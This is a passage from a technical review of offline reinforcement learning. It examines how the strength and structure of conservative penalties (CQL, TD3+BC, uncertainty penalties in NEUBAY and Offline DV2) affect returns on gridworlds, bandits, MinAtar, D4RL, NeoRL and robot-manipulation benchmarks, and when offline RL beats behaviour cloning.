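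They repeated the first experiment with neural networks on four games from MinAtar, a set of miniature Atari games. They approximated the best policy by training DQN, a standard online algorithm, until it stopped improving, then mixed its actions with random ones to produce datasets of 500,000 steps. They could test only the proximal penalty, because they had no way to compute a sound uncertainty penalty for a network.

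The broad pattern held, with the penalised algorithm matching imitation on near-optimal data and improving on it somewhat when the data was more varied. The exception was the game Freeway, where, on data of intermediate randomness, the naive algorithm played almost optimally while the penalised one barely beat imitation. The penalty therefore lost most of the improvement that the data made possible. It is unclear how far this generalises, because each setting had three trials and all four games used a single penalty weight that Buckman and colleagues had tuned on another game, Breakout. A smaller weight might have removed the loss on Freeway.

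### An arm that nobody has pulled

In the gridworld, a larger dataset eventually covers every move. *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* (Ni, Derman and colleagues, 2026) studies a two-armed bandit where the dataset contains pulls of only one arm, however large it is. Each pull gives a reward of 1 or 0. The arm in the dataset gives 1 half the time, and the other could give 1 with any probability.

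Ni and colleagues trained an ensemble of reward models on this dataset. The models' predictions were similar for the recorded arm but varied widely for the unseen one, where the estimated uncertainty was about ten times as large. The researchers then trained agents on the ensemble's predictions in episodes of 100 pulls, varying how much of this uncertainty they subtracted from each reward.

With a large enough penalty, the agent always pulls the recorded arm, regardless of the other arm's reward. With no penalty, it learns a history-dependent policy, in which each choice depends on the rewards received so far in the episode. It tries the unseen arm for a while and then settles on whichever arm seems better. This agent gets slightly less reward than the penalised one if the unseen arm is worse, and much more if it is better.

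The two losses are so unequal because exploration lasts only a few pulls, while an agent that avoids a better arm loses reward throughout the episode. For example, an agent might spend ten pulls on the unseen arm and then always identify the better arm correctly. If the unseen arm's average reward is 0.2, this agent collects 47 over the episode instead of 50. If the average is 0.9, it collects 90, while the penalised agent still collects 50.

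If every payout rate from 0 to 1 is equally likely for the unseen arm, the best policy averages 62.5 per episode, the ten-pull trial 61.25, and the recorded arm 50. If training subtracts a penalty of more than about 0.26 for each pull of the unseen arm, the ten-pull trial no longer looks worthwhile, although it would gain an average of 11.25 over the recorded arm. This penalty applies to every such pull, including those made only to learn whether the arm is any good.

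This argument depends on the assumed range of rewards. If unseen arms only give rewards between 0 and 0.5, the trial loses an average of 2.5 per episode and the penalised agent loses nothing. The spread of the ensemble's predictions for the unseen arm comes from the networks' design and initialisation, not from data, so an agent without a penalty relies on that spread being reasonable.

An agent also needs memory and more than one pull to use what it learns. The advantage in this bandit therefore depends on both removing the penalty and giving the agent memory.

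Ni and colleagues support the experiment with a theorem that compares two policies in the true environment. The robust-optimal policy has the highest worst-case return, and the Bayes-optimal policy has the highest average return over a posterior, the probabilities of the possible environments given the data. For skewed datasets like this one, they prove that the Bayes-optimal policy does better by a margin that depends on two measures of data quality, the robust-coverage ratio and the Bayesian-coverage ratio. The gap arises because the robust ratio can grow without limit, while averaging over the posterior keeps the Bayesian ratio bounded.

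### Pessimism that respects a symmetry

In both problems, more pessimism than the data requires leads to a worse policy. *Generalization in offline RL* (Weltevrede, Spaan and Böhmer, 2026) argues that the amount of pessimism can matter less than its structure, at least when the agent has to act in situations it did not train on.

The test problem is the Rotational Reacher, a simulated arm with a shoulder and an elbow. The shoulder sits somewhere on a circle, and the hand must reach the centre. The agent trains with the shoulder at four positions, 90 degrees apart, and the test uses 100 other positions. Rotating the whole scene doesn't change which joint movements are best, so the true action values are the same at every rotation. An agent that learns this symmetry from the four training positions can handle all the test positions.

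To isolate the effect of pessimism, Weltevrede and colleagues trained an ordinary network to reproduce target values for nine possible actions, rather than using offline RL. The exact optimum is unknown here, so they took the values and best actions from a DQN agent trained at one position and copied them to the other three.

The symmetric targets subtract the same amount from the value of every action except the best one, at every position. The asymmetric targets lower the values of two inferior actions by amounts that change as the shoulder moves around the circle. The level of pessimism is the largest gap between a true value and its target. The returns below are averages over 50 runs, on a scale where 1 is about the best possible.

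| Pessimism level | Symmetric, training | Symmetric, test | Asymmetric, training | Asymmetric, test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.98 | 0.76 | 0.98 | 0.76 |
| 0.1 | 1.00 | 0.92 | 1.00 | 0.73 |
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.68 |
| 10 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.51 | 0.23 |

When the pessimism is ten times the largest possible return, the test return is still 0.99 with symmetric targets but falls to 0.23 with asymmetric targets. The 0.23 overstates the problem with new positions, because that network also failed at the positions it trained on. The comparison at level 1 is cleaner because both networks are perfect in training. There, the test return is 0.99 with symmetric targets and 0.68 with asymmetric targets.

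A simpler problem from their proofs shows how asymmetry harms performance. An agent starts somewhere on a circle and has three actions. One ends the episode with a reward of 1, and the other two do nothing. With a discount factor of 0.95, doing nothing once and then taking the reward is worth 0.95. At the first of four training positions, the targets lower the value of neither useless action. They lower one by $\eta$ at the second position, both by $\eta$ at the third, and only the other by $\eta$ at the fourth. The rewarding action has the highest target at all four positions, so the agent chooses the best action at each of them.

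These four pairs of values are also rotations of one another. A network that learns the rotation will assign a value of $0.95+0.21\eta$ to one of the useless actions at the position halfway between the first two. At $\eta=1$ this is 1.16, which exceeds the rewarding action's value of 1, so the agent does nothing forever and earns 0. The network overestimates at this unseen position even though every target was at or below the true value.

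Weltevrede and colleagues prove two related theorems for infinitely wide networks. First, if symmetric targets separate the best action from the rest by a sufficient margin, the policy is optimal at the test positions with high probability, however pessimistic the targets are. Second, in some problems, mildly pessimistic asymmetric targets produce a worse policy than far more pessimistic symmetric ones.

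The "however large" part looks less well supported than the rest. To make the required margin independent of the pessimism, the proof assumes that a pessimistic value is no larger in magnitude than the true value. But lowering 0.95 by 10 gives −9.05, which violates that assumption. The proof therefore doesn't cover very heavy pessimism, although the experiment showed no harm at level 10.

The more important limit is that making the targets required knowing the best action in advance, because symmetric pessimism lowers the value of every other action. This widens the best action's lead, so small errors in the network are less likely to change the agent's choice. That probably explains why the test return rises from 0.76 to 0.99 as the pessimism increases. A real offline algorithm lowers the values of actions that the data doesn't support, and the best action may be among them. Both theorems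 assume that the targets already rank a best action first in training, so they don't cover the loss measured in the two-armed bandit.

Weltevrede and colleagues also ran IQL and CQL on the Reacher, with ten recorded episodes from a single shoulder position. Trained on expert episodes, IQL scored 0.49 at the test positions. Adding a consistency loss, which penalises the policy for responding differently to an observation and a rotated copy of it, raised the score to 0.98. On episodes in which the recorded agent acted at random 60% of the time, the consistency loss raised IQL's score from 0.32 to 0.85, while adding rotated copies to the training data instead raised it to 0.61. Both techniques raised CQL's score on that kind of data from 0.30 to 0.60.

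These gains are large, but they show only the benefit of enforcing a known symmetry. None of the comparisons varies how conservative IQL or CQL is, so they don't show whether adding structure helps more than changing the amount of conservatism. Applying the consistency loss only to IQL's value estimates made almost no difference on expert data (0.52 against 0.49), because the policy still trained on unrotated observations. All the results come from one environment, whose symmetry the researchers knew beforehand.

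### What small problems leave out

The gridworld's uncertainty penalty is based on how often each move appears in each square. Such counts are useless on a robot whose continuous joint angles almost never repeat. The method that performed best in the gridworld therefore had no counterpart even in MinAtar, and its success there is poor evidence of how well a rough substitute would perform.

Neural networks also fail for reasons unrelated to missing data. In the MinAtar runs, Buckman and colleagues found that returns varied widely from one update of the target network (the copy that supplies the backup targets) to the next. Many runs started well and later collapsed. To avoid divergence, they needed about 250,000 training steps per target update, while published methods typically used fewer than 10,000. A penalty that improves such a network's returns may be stabilizing training as well as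 discouraging actions the data doesn't support. Tables of values don't have this instability, so experiments on them can't separate the two effects.

The two-armed bandit leaves out dynamics. Pulling an arm doesn't change the state, so the agent never has to plan through a learned model whose errors build up step by step. A bad pull also loses at most one reward, whereas a walking robot that tries a bad action can fall and end the episode.

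Ni and colleagues tested whether the bandit result holds on simulated robots, using NEUBAY, a full-scale algorithm with no uncertainty penalty. Adding a heavy penalty significantly lowered returns on six of eight low-quality datasets, consistent with the bandit result. But on Hopper's medium dataset, adding a penalty raised the normalized score from 54.2 to 105.8.

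## Experiments that vary the strength of the penalty

In a penalty sweep, researchers train one algorithm several times on the same dataset and change only the strength of the penalty. With too little penalty, overestimated values usually spread through the backups and the policy fails. As the penalty increases, returns rise to a peak or a plateau, then fall as the policy comes closer to imitating the behavior in the data. The width of the plateau is very important in practice because a designer who can't test policies in the real environment has to guess a setting.

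### Why a heavy CQL penalty leads to imitation

The decline is easiest to explain for CQL. A softmax policy picks each action with probability proportional to $e^{Q(s,a)}$, so the negative logarithm of the probability it gives to action $a$ is $\log\sum_{a'}e^{Q(s,a')}-Q(s,a)$. The average of this quantity over the recorded actions is both CQL's penalty and the loss that behaviour cloning minimises. When $\alpha$ is very large, the temporal-difference error hardly matters, so CQL trains the softmax policy almost entirely by behaviour cloning.

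For a recorded action, setting the derivative of the loss to zero gives

$$Q(s,a)=\text{target}-\alpha\left(\frac{\mu(a|s)}{\hat\pi_\beta(a|s)}-1\right),$$

where $\mu$ is the softmax policy. The penalty lowers the value of any action that this policy chooses more often than the data does, even if the action is well supported.

Suppose two actions appear equally often in the dataset, with correct backup targets of 10 and 8, and training has already pushed the values of all unseen actions far below those targets. Solving the equation for several values of $\alpha$ gives the following results.

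| $\alpha$ | Gap between the two Q-values | Probability of the better action | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.00 | 88% | 9.76 |
| 1 | 1.04 | 74% | 9.48 |
| 5 | 0.34 | 58% | 9.17 |
| 20 | 0.10 | 52% | 9.05 |

Behaviour cloning would get 9. There is no failure at $\alpha=0$ because the example assumes away the unseen actions that cause it.

The effect of a given $\alpha$ also depends on the size of the rewards. If every reward were ten times as large, the targets would be 100 and 80, and $\alpha=1$ would reduce the gap only from 20 to 18, so the policy would still almost always choose the better action. A value of $\alpha$ that works on one task therefore can't be relied on to work on another.

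### Published choices of alpha

In *Challenges and Opportunities in Offline Reinforcement Learning from Visual Observations*, Lu, Ball and colleagues (2022) trained CQL on camera images of simulated robots. For each dataset, they tried $\alpha$ at 0.5, 1, 2, 5, 10 and 20 and kept the best value. On the cheetah-run running task, they chose 0.5 for random and medium-replay data, 1 for medium-expert, 10 for medium and 20 for expert.

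The chosen values of $\alpha$ differ by a factor of 40 on a single robot. They generally rise with data quality, except that the value for medium-expert data is only 1. Three of the five are at an end of the tested range, so the best $\alpha$ may be below 0.5 on the weak data and above 20 on the expert data.

Zheng, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *TACO*, ran a similar search over $\alpha$ values of 0.5, 1, 2, 4 and 8. On cheetah-run they chose 0.5 for medium data and 2 for medium-replay data, whereas Lu and colleagues had chosen 10 and 0.5. Both teams added CQL's penalty to the same image-based algorithm, DrQ-v2, but they used different recordings. Lu and colleagues used the larger value for medium data, while Zheng, Wang and colleagues used it for medium-replay data, and the two values for medium data differ by a factor of 20. A designer evidently can't choose $\alpha$ from labels such as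 "medium".

A list of chosen values doesn't show how much worse CQL would perform with a poor choice, and some of the choices may partly reflect luck. On the medium-expert data for a walking robot, CQL averaged 56.4 on a scale of 0 to 100, with a standard deviation of 38.4 across six training runs. With so much variation, one lucky run can determine which $\alpha$ looks best. On the humanoid robot, Lu and colleagues found that all six values performed equally well, but CQL scored less than 2 on every humanoid dataset, so none of them worked well.

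Because CQL's guarantee needs only a large enough $\alpha$, a designer can choose one without trial runs by raising it from a low value until the Q-values no longer diverge. The designer can detect divergence offline. For example, if no reward exceeds 1 and the discount factor is 0.99, no true value can exceed 100, so an estimate of 500 must be wrong. This rule avoids unnecessary conservatism but detects only large errors. It would miss an estimate of 60 for an action whose true value is 20, and a policy that prefers that action may do badly.

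### Weights on an imitation term

TD3+BC looks much less sensitive. Small changes around the default coefficient made little difference in Fujimoto and Gu's original sweep. Lu and colleagues added the same imitation term to DrQ-v2, tried coefficients of 1.5, 2.5 and 3.5, and saw no noticeable benefit from changing the default of 2.5. Zheng and colleagues found no significant difference between 2 and 3 on their image-based tasks.

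TD3+BC probably appears less sensitive than CQL to the weight of the penalty partly because it corrects for the scale of the rewards, which CQL does not. But the TD3+BC sweeps also cover a much narrower range of weights. The largest weight that Lu and colleagues tried for TD3+BC was 2.3 times the smallest, compared with 40 times for CQL, so part of the apparent difference in sensitivity may come from the choice of range.

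Conservatism can also reduce performance substantially even when returns change little around the default setting. In the earlier toy problem, where the best action is the origin and the data scatters around (2, 2), TD3+BC earns −6.05 at $\alpha=1.5$, −5.12 at 2.5 and −4.39 at 3.5, all far below the optimum of 0. Because the toy problem's critic is perfect, the policy would earn −0.32 at $\alpha=40$. That setting is well outside the range that anyone tests on robots, where critics are imperfect and it would probably fail.

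More recent sweeps give mixed results. *Mildly Conservative Regularized Evaluation for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2025) varies a conservatism weight $\omega$ from 0 to 2.5 on HalfCheetah's medium and expert datasets. Returns consistently fell when $\omega$ reached 2.0, whatever the values of two other coefficients. *Quantile Q-Learning* (2025) reports that scores barely changed with the weight on its policy constraint. That method also regularises its value estimates and makes them conservative, which may make the policy constraint largely redundant.

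### A sweep over 28 datasets

Ni and colleagues ran the broadest recent sweep in 2026, on NEUBAY, their algorithm without an uncertainty penalty. NEUBAY trains its agent inside an ensemble of learned simulators. For the sweep, they subtracted from each simulated reward

$$\lambda\,\frac{U(s,a)}{\bar U},$$

where $U$ is the spread of the ensemble's mean predictions and $\bar U$ is the average of $U$ over the dataset. At $\lambda=1$, a step of average uncertainty therefore costs one unit of reward.

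The averages below cover D4RL's walking and running robots, the same robots in the NeoRL benchmark, a robotic hand (Adroit), and a four-legged robot in a maze (AntMaze). The Adroit and AntMaze averages exclude datasets on which NEUBAY scored about zero at every setting tried.

| Benchmark | $\lambda=0$ | 0.04 | 0.2 | 1 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| D4RL locomotion (12 datasets) | 80.1 | 79.8 | 80.4 | 73.1 | 57.4 |
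| NeoRL locomotion (9) | 64.7 | 61.5 | 59.8 | 58.3 | 42.5 |
| Adroit (3) | 42.2 | 33.7 | 34.2 | 38.1 | 34.1 |
| AntMaze (4) | 43.2 | 5.0 | 3.2 | 4.2 | 12.0 |

The D4RL row looks flat from 0 to 0.2 and then declines, but the individual datasets look quite different. The last column of the next table lists the tested penalties that scored within 5 points of the best result in each row.

| Dataset | $\lambda=0$ | 0.04 | 0.2 | 1 | 5 | Within 5 points of best |
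|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah random | 37.0 | 35.6 | 32.7 | 19.3 | 1.2 | 0 to 0.2 |
| Hopper random | 24.5 | 48.2 | 40.1 | 31.6 | 18.8 | 0.04 only |
| Walker2d random | 34.1 | 33.0 | 34.2 | 23.3 | 0.0 | 0 to 0.2 |
| HalfCheetah medium-replay | 72.1 | 72.0 | 70.1 | 63.5 | 52.1 | 0 to 0.2 |
| Hopper medium-replay | 110.6 | 110.9 | 97.6 | 95.3 | 28.8 | 0 to 0.04 |
| Walker2d medium-replay | 99.3 | 87.4 | 93.5 | 86.7 | 72.8 | 0 only |
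| HalfCheetah medium | 78.6 | 77.5 | 70.7 | 59.8 | 54.6 | 0 to 0.04 |
| Hopper medium | 54.2 | 52.2 | 105.8 | 74.0 | 64.8 | 0.2 only |
| Walker2d medium | 106.4 | 96.6 | 77.9 | 93.6 | 81.9 | 0 only |
| HalfCheetah medium-expert | 109.4 | 107.7 | 112.7 | 110.3 | 96.4 | 0 to 1 |
| Hopper medium-expert | 114.8 | 114.4 | 113.5 | 110.3 | 110.1 | 0 to 5 |
| Walker2d medium-expert | 120.6 | 121.5 | 116.2 | 109.3 | 107.4 | 0 to 0.04 |

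Increasing the penalty from zero to 0.2 raises the average over the twelve datasets by only 0.3 points, because large gains and losses nearly cancel. Four datasets gain a total of 70.6 points and eight lose a total of 67.2. Hopper medium accounts for 51.6 points of the gain, and the average over the other eleven datasets falls from 82.5 to 78.1.

Hopper medium also has the narrowest peak. A penalty of 0.04 doesn't improve its score, and a penalty of 1 loses 32 of the 52 points gained at 0.2. On Hopper medium-expert, any penalty from 0 to 5 gives nearly the same score.

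Results on NeoRL contradict the idea that Hopper needs a penalty and Walker2d does not. A penalty of 0.2 lowers the average over the three Hopper datasets from 74.3 to 60.4, while a penalty of 1 raises the Walker2d average from 52.4 to 56.7. NeoRL's data comes from more deterministic policies and covers fewer actions. The right penalty seems to depend on the combination of robot and dataset.

Choosing the best of the five penalties for each D4RL dataset would raise the average to 86.8. Almost all of the gain over using no penalty comes from Hopper's random and medium data. The 86.8 also depends on oracle tuning, since nothing in the datasets identified the best penalty beforehand.

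The plateau widths are uncertain because scores vary widely between training runs. In the main results without a penalty, which average six runs, the standard deviation was 28.5 on Hopper random, 23.0 on Walker2d medium and 19.3 on Walker2d medium-replay. On Walker2d medium, the score falls to 77.9 at $\lambda=0.2$ and recovers to 93.6 at $\lambda=1$, which probably reflects noise more than a benefit of the heavier penalty. The rise on Hopper medium is much larger than the standard deviation of 7.2 on that dataset.

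The comparison is also biased towards having no penalty. Ni and colleagues tuned the learning rate and the share of real data in training for $\lambda=0$, then kept those settings at every other $\lambda$. On 11 of the 12 D4RL datasets they used at least 50% real data, which they describe as a softer form of regularisation, whereas conservative methods often use 5%. Adding a penalty may therefore have regularised the method too much, and retuning it for each $\lambda$ might have given better results. The losses in the table come from adding a penalty to an algorithm designed to work without one, and they may overstate the cost for an algorithm designed around a penalty.

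### When the penalty outweighs the reward

Part of the difference between datasets comes from the size of the penalty relative to the reward per step. On HalfCheetah random, NEUBAY's score of 37.0 corresponds to a return of about 4,300 over 1,000 steps, or 4.3 per step. At $\lambda=5$, the penalty for an action of average uncertainty is 5, which outweighs that reward, and the score falls to 1.2. On HalfCheetah medium-expert, the policy receives about 13.3 per step, so running fast still yields a large positive reward after the same penalty, and the score falls only to 96.4.

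AntMaze is an extreme case because the robot receives no reward until it reaches the goal. On the U-shaped maze with varied starting points, a penalty of 0.04 reduced the score from 74.4 to 0.8. Suppose the reward for reaching the goal is 1, the discount factor is 0.99, and standing near the start involves almost no uncertainty. After $n$ steps of average uncertainty at $\lambda=0.04$, the accumulated penalty is $4(1-0.99^n)$ and the discounted reward is $0.99^n$. From 23 steps on, the penalty exceeds the reward, so the agent gets a higher return by staying near the start. The longer mazes take far more than 23 steps.

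This doesn't explain why the average over the AntMaze datasets rises again to 12.0 at $\lambda=5$, perhaps because reaching the goal ends the episode and prevents further penalties. Still, a penalty that is negligible for a running robot can prevent all progress on a task with rare rewards, so its strength needs to be judged against the rewards available per step.

### Rollout length and the discount factor

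Most methods collapse without a penalty, but NEUBAY shows no failure at $\lambda=0$ in the D4RL results above, largely because it uses long rollouts (sequences of simulated steps). After a rollout of $H$ steps, the backup target contains $H$ simulated rewards plus $\gamma^H$ times the estimated value of the last state. At $\gamma=0.99$, the estimated value keeps 90% of its weight after 10 steps but only 8% after 256, and any overestimate in it shrinks by the same factor.

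When Ni and colleagues limited rollouts to 10 steps, still with no penalty ($\lambda=0$), the average score over the 12 D4RL datasets fell from 80.1 to 24.8. Whether the penalty can be removed without a large drop in performance therefore depends on rollout length.

Offline DV2, a model-based method that Lu and colleagues built for images, shows the reverse. It subtracts an uncertainty penalty, with $\lambda$ between 3 and 10, and works best with 5-step rollouts. Returns fell by 6.1% on average with 2-step rollouts and by 15.8% with 15-step rollouts. The two methods differ in many other ways, including how accurate their simulators remain over long rollouts, but their results suggest that designers should tune the penalty and rollout length together.

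Lowering the discount factor also reduces the weight on the estimated value. After a 10-step rollout, that weight is 90% at $\gamma=0.99$ and 60% at $\gamma=0.95$. Ni and colleagues recommend a lower discount factor as one remedy for overestimation, but it makes the agent more short-sighted. A reward 100 steps away counts for 37% of its size at $\gamma=0.99$ and 0.6% at $\gamma=0.95$.

The discount factor $\gamma$ also affects how large a penalty on distance from the behaviour policy can be before it forces pure imitation. Buckman and colleagues put this threshold at $1-\gamma$, so a penalty of 0.02 forces imitation when $\gamma$ is 0.99 (a threshold of 0.01) but not when $\gamma$ is 0.95 (a threshold of 0.05).

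Longer backups need not change the best penalty when they use recorded steps instead of simulated ones. *Peng's Q(λ) for Conservative Value Estimation in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) combines a CQL-style penalty with backups over several recorded steps. Lengthening the recorded sequences from 5 to 10 steps changed each score by at most 1.4 points across six D4RL datasets. Retuning afterwards never changed the penalty strength $\alpha$, though it changed the weighting of the later steps on two datasets.

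### Ensemble size and bad uncertainty estimates

An uncertainty penalty multiplies $\lambda$ by an estimate of the model's uncertainty, and tuning $\lambda$ can't correct a bad estimate. Lu and colleagues found this problem when they trained Offline DV2 on expert data from a walking task. They measured the penalty on states from a random policy, which should be least familiar to a model trained only on expert recordings, but that model's average uncertainty was 0.262, compared with 0.341 for a model trained on medium data. The expert-trained model's uncertainty also varied little from state to state. Raising $\lambda$ can't fix this, because a nearly constant penalty hardly changes which action looks best. Offline DV2 scored 4.8 out of 100 after training on the expert data.

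The estimate is also less accurate when the ensemble has fewer models. If the models' predictions are roughly normally distributed, the measured spread has a typical error of about 35% with 5 models and 7% with 100. The same $\lambda$ can therefore produce quite different penalties for the same action from one small ensemble to the next.

Ni and colleagues varied the ensemble size without a penalty. Reducing it from 100 models to 20 lowered the D4RL average from 80.1 to 71.6, and using only 5 lowered it to 65.9. The NeoRL average fell less, from 64.7 to 59.8 with 5 models. Hopper medium-replay fell from 110.6 to 75.2, a larger loss than $\lambda=1$ caused with the full ensemble. They did not combine smaller ensembles with a penalty, so it remains open whether a penalty would recover some of this loss or whether noisier estimates would make the penalty less effective.

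## Comparisons with plain imitation of the data

A strong enough penalty reduces CQL or TD3+BC to behaviour cloning, and on some datasets an ordinary penalty is strong enough. Comparing a method with behaviour cloning on the same data shows whether it learned anything useful from the rewards. Some conservative methods score far below behaviour cloning. Conservatism alone can't easily explain that, because the most conservative policy would be the cloned one.

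### How narrow data leads to imitation

A dataset is narrow if the behaviour policy takes nearly the same action whenever it reaches a given state. Almost every better action is then missing from the data, so the penalty applies to nearly every possible improvement.

One common policy constraint maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi}[Q(s,a)]-w\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_\beta),$$

where KL is the Kullback–Leibler penalty and $w$ is its strength. Suppose the recorded actions in some state follow a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$, and the estimated value rises by $g$ for each unit added to the action. The best policy then has the same spread as the data, and its mean moves by $\sigma^2g/w$. With $g=w=1$, the mean moves by 0.25 if $\sigma=0.5$ but only by 0.01 if $\sigma=0.1$. Making the data five times narrower cuts the estimated gain by a factor of 25, although the rewards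 and the penalty strength are the same.

IQL becomes exact imitation when the behaviour policy is deterministic. With one recorded action per state, $V(s)$ equals that action's Q-value, so every imitation weight is $e^0=1$. CQL's penalty is smallest when the policy puts all its probability on the recorded action. TD3+BC is a partial exception because its imitation term does not depend on the spread of the data. A given slope in the critic therefore moves the policy equally far on narrow and wide data, but narrow data provide little evidence for that slope.

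A small distance between the policy's actions and the recorded ones is the easiest sign of collapse to check, because it requires no trial runs. It isn't conclusive, since a slight change of direction at a doorway can decide a whole episode. A return close to the behaviour policy's is another sign, but gains in some states can cancel losses in others. The most direct test is to retrain on the same data with different rewards. If the policy's actions hardly change, the rewards had little influence on it. MOPO's behaviour did change with the rewards, as it learned to jump from recordings of running when the rewards were changed to favour jumping.

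Collapse costs little when the data comes from an expert, because copying an expert already gives a high return.

### When offline RL should beat cloning

The most detailed argument that offline RL can win even on expert data comes from Kumar, Hong and colleagues (2022), in *When Should We Prefer Offline Reinforcement Learning over Behavioral Cloning?* They compare worst-case limits on suboptimality in tasks with sparse rewards, where an episode's total return is at most 1. Let $C^*$ be Jiang and Xie's ratio $C_\pi$ for the optimal policy, which grows as the data covers that policy less well. With $|S|$ states, $N$ recorded transitions and an effective horizon of $H=1/(1-\gamma)$, the limits are, apart from constants and logarithmic factors,

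$$\text{cloning: }\frac{(C^*-1)H}{2}+\frac{|S|H}{N},\qquad \text{conservative RL: }\sqrt{\frac{C^*|S|H}{N}}+\frac{C^*|S|H}{N}.$$

If the data comes from the optimal policy, $C^*=1$ and the upper bound on cloning's loss is $|S|H/N$. Kumar and colleagues prove that no method can improve on this bound in the worst case, because all of the loss comes from states missing from the dataset.

If the expert is slightly imperfect, cloning can have a higher limit than conservative RL. With 50 states, 100,000 transitions and a horizon of 100, the limits at $C^*=1$ are 0.05 for cloning and 0.27 for conservative RL. At $C^*=1.01$, cloning's limit rises to 0.55, while conservative RL's barely changes. Ten times as much data would lower the limit for conservative RL to 0.08 but leave cloning's above 0.5. $C^*$ can exceed 1 because the expert makes occasional mistakes, or because a robot starts from different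 positions than those in the data.

Offline RL can also outperform imitation when only a few states are critical, those where few actions are good enough. For example, a robot can approach an object in many ways but must close its gripper precisely. Offline RL can learn from the rewards that most approaches work, whereas imitation tries to reproduce the ones in the data. The supporting theorem assumes that every action appears some minimum number of times in every state, so it doesn't apply to narrow data.

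When noisy data covers the optimal policy's main states and actions, the upper bound on suboptimality for conservative RL grows with $\sqrt H$, where $H$ is the horizon, compared with $H$ for cloning the same amount of expert data. The noisy data includes mistakes and recoveries that the expert data lacks.

Kumar and colleagues first checked these predictions on 10-by-10 gridworlds. Cloning did best on data from the optimal policy, but offline RL did much better when the starting positions changed. They then compared cloning with CQL on the AntMaze robot, simulated robot arms that learn from images, and the Adroit hand. The table gives percentage success rates on expert data, averaged over three training runs.

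| Task | Cloning | Untuned CQL | Tuned CQL |
|---|---|---|---|
| AntMaze medium | 53.2 | 20.8 | 55.9 |
| AntMaze large | 4.8 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| AntMaze medium, varied starts | 55.2 | 19.0 | 67.0 |
| AntMaze large, varied starts | 1.3 | 0.0 | 5.1 |
| Arm: pick, place, open, grasp | 14.5 | 12.3 | 23.5 |
| Arm: close, open, grasp | 17.4 | 20.0 | 49.7 |
| Arm: open, grasp | 33.2 | 22.8 | 51.9 |
| Hand: hammer | 71.0 | 62.5 | 78.1 |
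| Hand: door | 86.3 | 70.3 | 79.1 |
| Hand: pen | 73.0 | 64.0 | 74.1 |
| Hand: relocate | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

Untuned CQL beats cloning on one of eleven tasks, and tuned CQL beats it on eight. Several of those eight leads are smaller than the variation between runs, and the clearest are on the robot arm tasks. The comparison slightly favours cloning, because Kumar and colleagues used the simulator to pick cloning's best checkpoint but tuned CQL without trial runs.

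Most of CQL's improvement came without any change in $\alpha$. On the arm tasks, both versions used $\alpha=1$, but the tuned one stopped training at 200,000 steps, when its Q-values peaked, instead of a million. On the medium AntMaze tasks, $\alpha$ stayed at 0.1 and the improvement came from an extra regulariser on the Q-network. On the hammer task, $\alpha$ fell from 10 to 1, but the tuned version also added dropout to the Q-network, which randomly switches off some units during training. These results suggest that untuned CQL lost to cloning mainly because of how its networks were trained, and less because of the penalty's strength.

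Noisy data made a larger difference than tuning. On the three arm tasks, CQL trained on noisy expert data succeeded 85.7%, 90.3% and 92.4% of the time, in the order of the table. Policies cloned from the same amount of clean expert data succeeded 14.5%, 17.4% and 33.2% of the time. Tuned CQL also beat cloning on expert data from seven Atari games, and its lead was larger with noisy data.

### Human demonstrations

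The strongest contrary results come from Mandlekar, Xu and colleagues (2021), in *What Matters in Learning from Offline Human Demonstrations for Robot Manipulation*. They collected demonstrations by people remotely controlling simulated robot arms. For each task, one dataset held 200 demonstrations by a single experienced operator, and another held 300 by six operators of varying skill. For two tasks, they also recorded an RL agent at various stages of its training.

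They tested ordinary cloning, cloning with a recurrent network (which can remember earlier observations), and two offline RL methods, CQL and batch-constrained Q-learning (BCQ). BCQ trains a generative model to propose actions like those in the data, adjusts the proposals slightly and chooses the one with the highest Q-value. The only reward was for completing the task. These are some of the success rates in percent.

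| Task and data | Cloning | Cloning with memory | BCQ | CQL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lift a cube, RL agent | 65.3 | 70.7 | 91.3 | 64.0 |
| Move a can, RL agent | 64.7 | 68.7 | 75.3 | 1.3 |
| Move a can, one operator | 95.3 | 100.0 | 88.7 | 38.0 |
| Fit a square nut, one operator | 78.7 | 84.0 | 50.0 | 5.3 |
| Move a can, six operators | 86.0 | 100.0 | 62.7 | 22.0 |
| Fit a square nut, six operators | 52.7 | 78.0 | 14.0 | 0.7 |
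| Move a can, paired attempts | 64.0 | 70.0 | 44.7 | 6.0 |

In the paired dataset, each starting position has one successful attempt and one failed attempt. A method that uses the rewards should copy the successes, while behavioral cloning copies both. CQL succeeded 6% of the time, compared with 64% for behavioral cloning.

Closer imitation would have raised CQL's score here, so too much imitation can't be the problem. BCQ's results also suggest faulty Q-values. BCQ takes the proposed action with the highest Q-value. If it chose among the proposals at random, it would be roughly a behavioural clone, yet it did much worse than the clone on most of the human data. Choosing by Q-value seems to have favoured actions that the critic overestimated.

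Mandlekar and colleagues tested every method's checkpoints in the simulator and reported the best one, so stopping training too late doesn't explain these results either. CQL already had the benefit of checkpoint selection, which raised its scores on Kumar and colleagues' arm tasks. Changes to its networks or penalty might still have improved it.

People also act on information missing from the current observation, such as what they tried a moment ago. Giving the cloned policy memory raised its success rate from 17.3% to 71.3% on a task where two arms pass a hammer between them. CQL and BCQ had no comparable memory, so part of the performance gap between them and the best cloned policy is not due to conservatism.

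### Narrow datasets from working systems

Operators of factories and power systems seldom experiment, so their records are narrow. Qin, Gao and colleagues (2021) built the *NeoRL* benchmark to imitate such records. They saved SAC policies at about 25%, 50% and 75% of the expert return and, on most tasks, added noise to 20% of the actions during recording. The 51 datasets cover simulated walking robots, industrial control, share trading and energy storage in buildings. Most tasks come with 99, 999 or 9,999 recorded episodes.

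Qin and colleagues compared six offline RL methods with behavior cloning, and 153 of the 306 results failed to beat it. Even on narrow data, CQL beat cloning on 84% of the tasks, compared with 45% for BCQ and 25% for MOPO. However, the team chose each method's settings by testing policies in the real environment.

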